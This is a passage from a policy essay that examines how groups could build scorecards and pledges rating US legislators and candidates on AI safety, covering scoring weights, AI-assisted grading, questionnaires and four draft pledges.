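An earlier vote was just as hard to interpret. In September, Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican bill to shield households from data centers' energy costs. According to *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026), this denied Republicans a success before the midterms. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described the electricity measure then before Congress as relatively toothless. A senator who wanted data centers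 to pay could easily have voted against both bills.

Lopsided votes can hide differences between legislators. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year block on most state AI regulation. If a scorecard counts that vote, nearly every senator gets credit for defending state laws, including those who would support a shorter or narrower block.

Members can co-sponsor a bill even if party leaders haven't scheduled a vote on it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing party leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. Other members could have co-sponsored it in the meantime. But co-sponsoring a bill takes little effort and doesn't show who would fight for it. Counting co-sponsors would not have distinguished Alex Bores, the best-known sponsor of New York's AI safety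 law, from Micah Lasher.

Some lobbies with few floor votes to count combine many kinds of evidence. AJP Action, which lobbies for Palestinian rights, rated House members on 42 items, including floor votes, bills, statements and letters to colleagues. C4IP's *Interactive Congressional Scorecard* (2026), on patents and copyright, counts members' political, legislative and policy activity across four Congresses. This produces a fuller record, but the group has to decide how to weight each item. If all items count equally, a member who signs five letters outscores one who casts a single difficult vote.

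Statements are available for almost every candidate, but they are the easiest evidence to change. When the NOTUS reporter asked members whether they agreed with their classification, anxious staff from Democratic offices got in touch to say that "critical" of AI was too simple. One of these Democrats, Dave Min, had warned of a possible "revolution" over AI's effects. He sent a milder statement that also praised innovation, and the reporter moved him to "mixed". In all, a dozen Democrats left the critical category without having to change a vote. It was fair to ask them, and their replies show that members' offices care about such labels.

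### How the choice of items can reverse a ranking

Suppose a group scores eight items. Four are easy, such as banning sexual deepfakes or funding a study of AI. The other four are hard, such as requiring independent tests or letting a regulator stop a model's release. Legislator A sides with the group on all four easy items and two of the hard ones. Legislator B sides with it on one easy item and all four hard ones.

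| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All eight items count equally | 75% | 62.5% |
| Each hard item counts double | 66.7% | 75% |
| Only the hard items count | 50% | 100% |

If a hard item counts one and a half times as much as an easy one, both legislators score 70%. If it counts for more than that, B scores higher, although neither legislator's record has changed.

If the group cares about catastrophe, B is probably the better ally, because a study or a deepfake ban would do little to prevent one. B may also have had good reasons for opposing the easy bills, as Baldwin and Merkley had in the Senate. But an item can be unpopular because it is a bad idea, so the group shouldn't give it extra weight just for being unpopular.

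Counting only the hard items creates artificial extremism, because a legislator who supports every easy item but no hard ones gets zero, the same as someone who opposes everything. That would be a serious mistake if the group needs this legislator as the 60th vote for a testing law. The group could instead publish two scores and set the weights before anyone votes, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing weights to favour its friends.

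### Who should do the grading?

Amram had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, grade everyone first, then checked nearly every senator's grade by hand and changed a few, but has not checked the House as thoroughly. If Claude misjudged 5% of the 435 representatives, about 22 would have the wrong grade, and a rival could use any of those grades in an advertisement.

Roe (2026) had tried something similar in January in *What Washington says about AGI*. Claude searched for politicians' statements, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored their concern about existential risk and how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Roe warned that such summaries were subjective and noisy, and found that few members had made public statements taking AGI seriously. Ten months later, Amram counted 42 senators who were serious about catastrophic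 risk. Politicians had certainly become more worried in between, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the two counts used different graders and measured different things.

Using Claude also raises a conflict of interest. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to Public First, the network that supports stronger AI rules, so a politician with a bad grade could complain that it came from the product of a company with a stake in AI policy. The easiest answer is to publish the statement each grade is based on, so anyone can check the grade. A second model from another company could also grade the same evidence, and a person could decide the cases where the two disagree.

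The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies, is the best precedent for grading AI policy. It uses an independent review panel, publishes its grading sheets and includes a section on the method's limitations. A rating of politicians could do all three, ideally with reviewers from both parties.

Challengers are harder to grade because many have never held office. Penta scored incumbents and any challenger polling above 40% in a two-way primary, or above 25% in a larger one. A cutoff like this keeps the work manageable, but it would have left out Bores, the candidate who did most to make AI an election issue. He was reportedly polling in single digits when the attacks on him began.

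A questionnaire avoids this problem. Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm, planned to ask candidates for the House, Senate, governor and attorney general about transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers, and the balance between federal and state rules, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Since the group has ties to super PACs that spend millions, candidates have a strong reason to answer and an equally strong one to give the answers it wants. A scorecard could mark grades that are based only on a questionnaire, as the NRA does with its AQ grade.

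### Should data centers and child safety count?

Including data centers and child safety would make a scorecard relevant to many more voters. It would also give the group more bills to score, so it could rely less on statements.

But a combined score would no longer measure a candidate's record on AI risk. A senator who fought every data center and voted against safety tests could outscore one who did the reverse. Including data centers could also make it harder for a group to win Republican allies, because in Newsweek's averages they are the category on which Republicans do worst and the only one on which the parties are far apart. LCV has a similar problem when it scores votes on election law.

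A very broad standard can also hide where a politician stands on AI safety. OpenPolicy AI, a small project, rates politicians against five international principles, including inclusive growth, fairness and accountability. Only one of the five is mainly about security and safety, so a politician could score well overall without supporting any limit on dangerous systems.

Separate grades would solve most of this. A scorecard could grade candidates separately on catastrophic risk, children and data centers, much as the Future of Life Institute assesses companies' "Current Harms" and "Existential Safety" in different sections. Some voters will look only at the grade they care about, which is fine as long as the group never averages the three.

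### Four possible pledges

Candidates readily sign some pledges because the pledges are almost impossible to break. ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, invites every candidate to promise to "support" steady increases in research funding and to protect existing health laws. It treats the responses as a public record and endorses nobody. The pledge may help start conversations, but a signer could vote against one increase and plausibly say she supported a smaller one.

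The tax pledge binds more tightly because one recorded vote can break it. The table applies that standard to four draft promises on AI.

| Draft promise | How clear is it? | How can voters check it? | Cost to the signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will vote for independent safety tests before the release of the most advanced AI models | Needs definitions of "independent" and "most advanced" | Only when a bill reaches a vote | Low with voters, higher with industry donors |
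| I will vote against any bill that overrides state AI safety laws | Fairly clear | One recorded vote can break it | Rules out some compromises |
| I will co-sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Clear, if tied to a fixed text | Public lists of co-sponsors | High, because the bill would pause advanced AI development |
| I will refuse money from the AI industry | Depends on who counts as the industry | Contribution records, often late | Small for a candidate the industry would not fund |

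The testing promise is the closest to what AI safety groups want from Congress. In September 2026, a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and scrutiny of models before companies use them internally. A pledge that covers only release would miss a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use, so it would be better to promise testing "before anyone uses" a model.

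The harder problem is that a signer can always find fault with a particular bill. A pledge could limit this by naming a model law. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill that would have the energy secretary set up a federal testing programme within 90 days. The bill tracker LegisTrack lists further provisions, including assessments by outsiders and fines of $1 million a day. A signer who promised to support any bill at least as strict would find it harder to justify opposing one, though people could still argue about what counts as equally strict.

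A promise to protect state laws is easier to enforce, because a signer breaks it by voting to override those laws and still keeps it if leaders never hold a vote. But it could force the signer to oppose a good bill. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed national safety guidelines that would also have stopped states from regulating AI developers. The signer would have to reject a future version even if it had strong federal rules. The coalition's letter is similarly firm, asking Congress to set a strong minimum standard and leave states free to go further.

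An AI pledge could make an exception, as Norquist's does for some cuts in deductions. It could forbid overriding state safety laws unless the same bill requires independent tests. It would be easy to check whether a bill contains that requirement, and the signer would know exactly what to ask for in a negotiation. This seems better than either promise on its own, although Congress could still satisfy the wording by requiring a weak test.

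Support for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the easiest promise to check now, because members of Congress can already co-sponsor it. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition asking them to do so, says the bill would pause the most advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The bill would also prohibit AI that exceeds human capabilities or that people cannot control. A pledge should refer to the bill's text instead of its number, because the bill expires with this Congress on 3 January 2027 and a pledge that cited only the number would become meaningless within weeks.

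Few politicians are likely to sign such a pledge, so it would help a group identify committed allies but would do little to build a majority. A group that made signing a condition of its support would turn away legislators who wanted compulsory testing but opposed a pause.

The pledge about money is the hardest to define. Gage attributes $27.9 million of AI super PACs' spending on federal races to groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million to groups wanting stronger rules. Some donors to the groups wanting stronger rules also work in the AI industry, including Anthropic's chief executive. A pledge to refuse all industry money would therefore cover people who want AI regulated, while a pledge to refuse money only from the side favouring light regulation would look like an endorsement of Anthropic.

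Money from a company that wants regulation can still discourage criticism. A staffer for the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, built an AI program to track politicians' posts. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that when a former Anthropic researcher publicly warned about AI, the program suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the warning because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, but the suggestion shows the kind of calculation the pledge is meant to prevent.

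A candidate also can't stop a super PAC from spending on her behalf, perhaps on ads that never mention AI. But she could promise to publicly ask such groups to stay out of her race, and voters could check whether she did.

### Objections and safeguards

AI policy goes out of date faster than tax policy. A pledge that defined dangerous models by the computing power used to train them might exempt the most dangerous ones two years later. Unlike Norquist's tax pledge, an AI pledge should therefore expire after one Congress, so that the group has to update it and the candidate has to decide again whether to sign. The 2025 testing bill was also set to expire, seven years after passage, unless Congress renewed it.

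Old positions can be misleading too. AJP Action ignored members' statements about Palestinians from before the attacks of 7 October 2023, because it thought the politics had changed completely. C4IP's *2024 Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2024) counted older activity but gave it less weight than recent activity. C4IP's method seems safer for AI, since a politician who became worried only after the midterms may be less reliable than one who sponsored a bill when it was unpopular.

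Rating candidates is also difficult because experts disagree about what would reduce the risk. Some want a pause, while others think a pause would let less careful developers take the lead. A scorecard that treats one answer as correct can make a thoughtful opponent look reckless. Amram grades members' concern and also lists their positions on four safety topics. A group could go further and grade only what most safety organisations agree on, such as independent audits, and report positions on a pause without marking them right or wrong. It would also help to publish the rubric, including which votes will count, before members vote.

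One party may still capture the issue. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the front-runners for the 2028 presidential nominations have already drawn clear dividing lines on AI. If those lines become party positions, voters will soon learn little more from a candidate's grade than from the party label, as is true of the NRA's grades. A group can slow this down by copying the NRA's old rule of supporting an incumbent with a good record, from either party, over an equally good challenger. That would sometimes mean backing a Republican when most of the group's donors wanted a Democrat to win.

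Scorecards can also give too much credit for easy promises. A senator can get an A for saying that AI threatens humanity and then do nothing about it. Scorecards could prevent this by capping the grade for words alone at B and reserving an A for someone who has sponsored a serious bill, cast a difficult vote or signed a pledge specific enough that a single vote could break it. To get an A, Van Hollen would then have to point to something he had done, while a challenger with no voting record could still get one by signing such a pledge.
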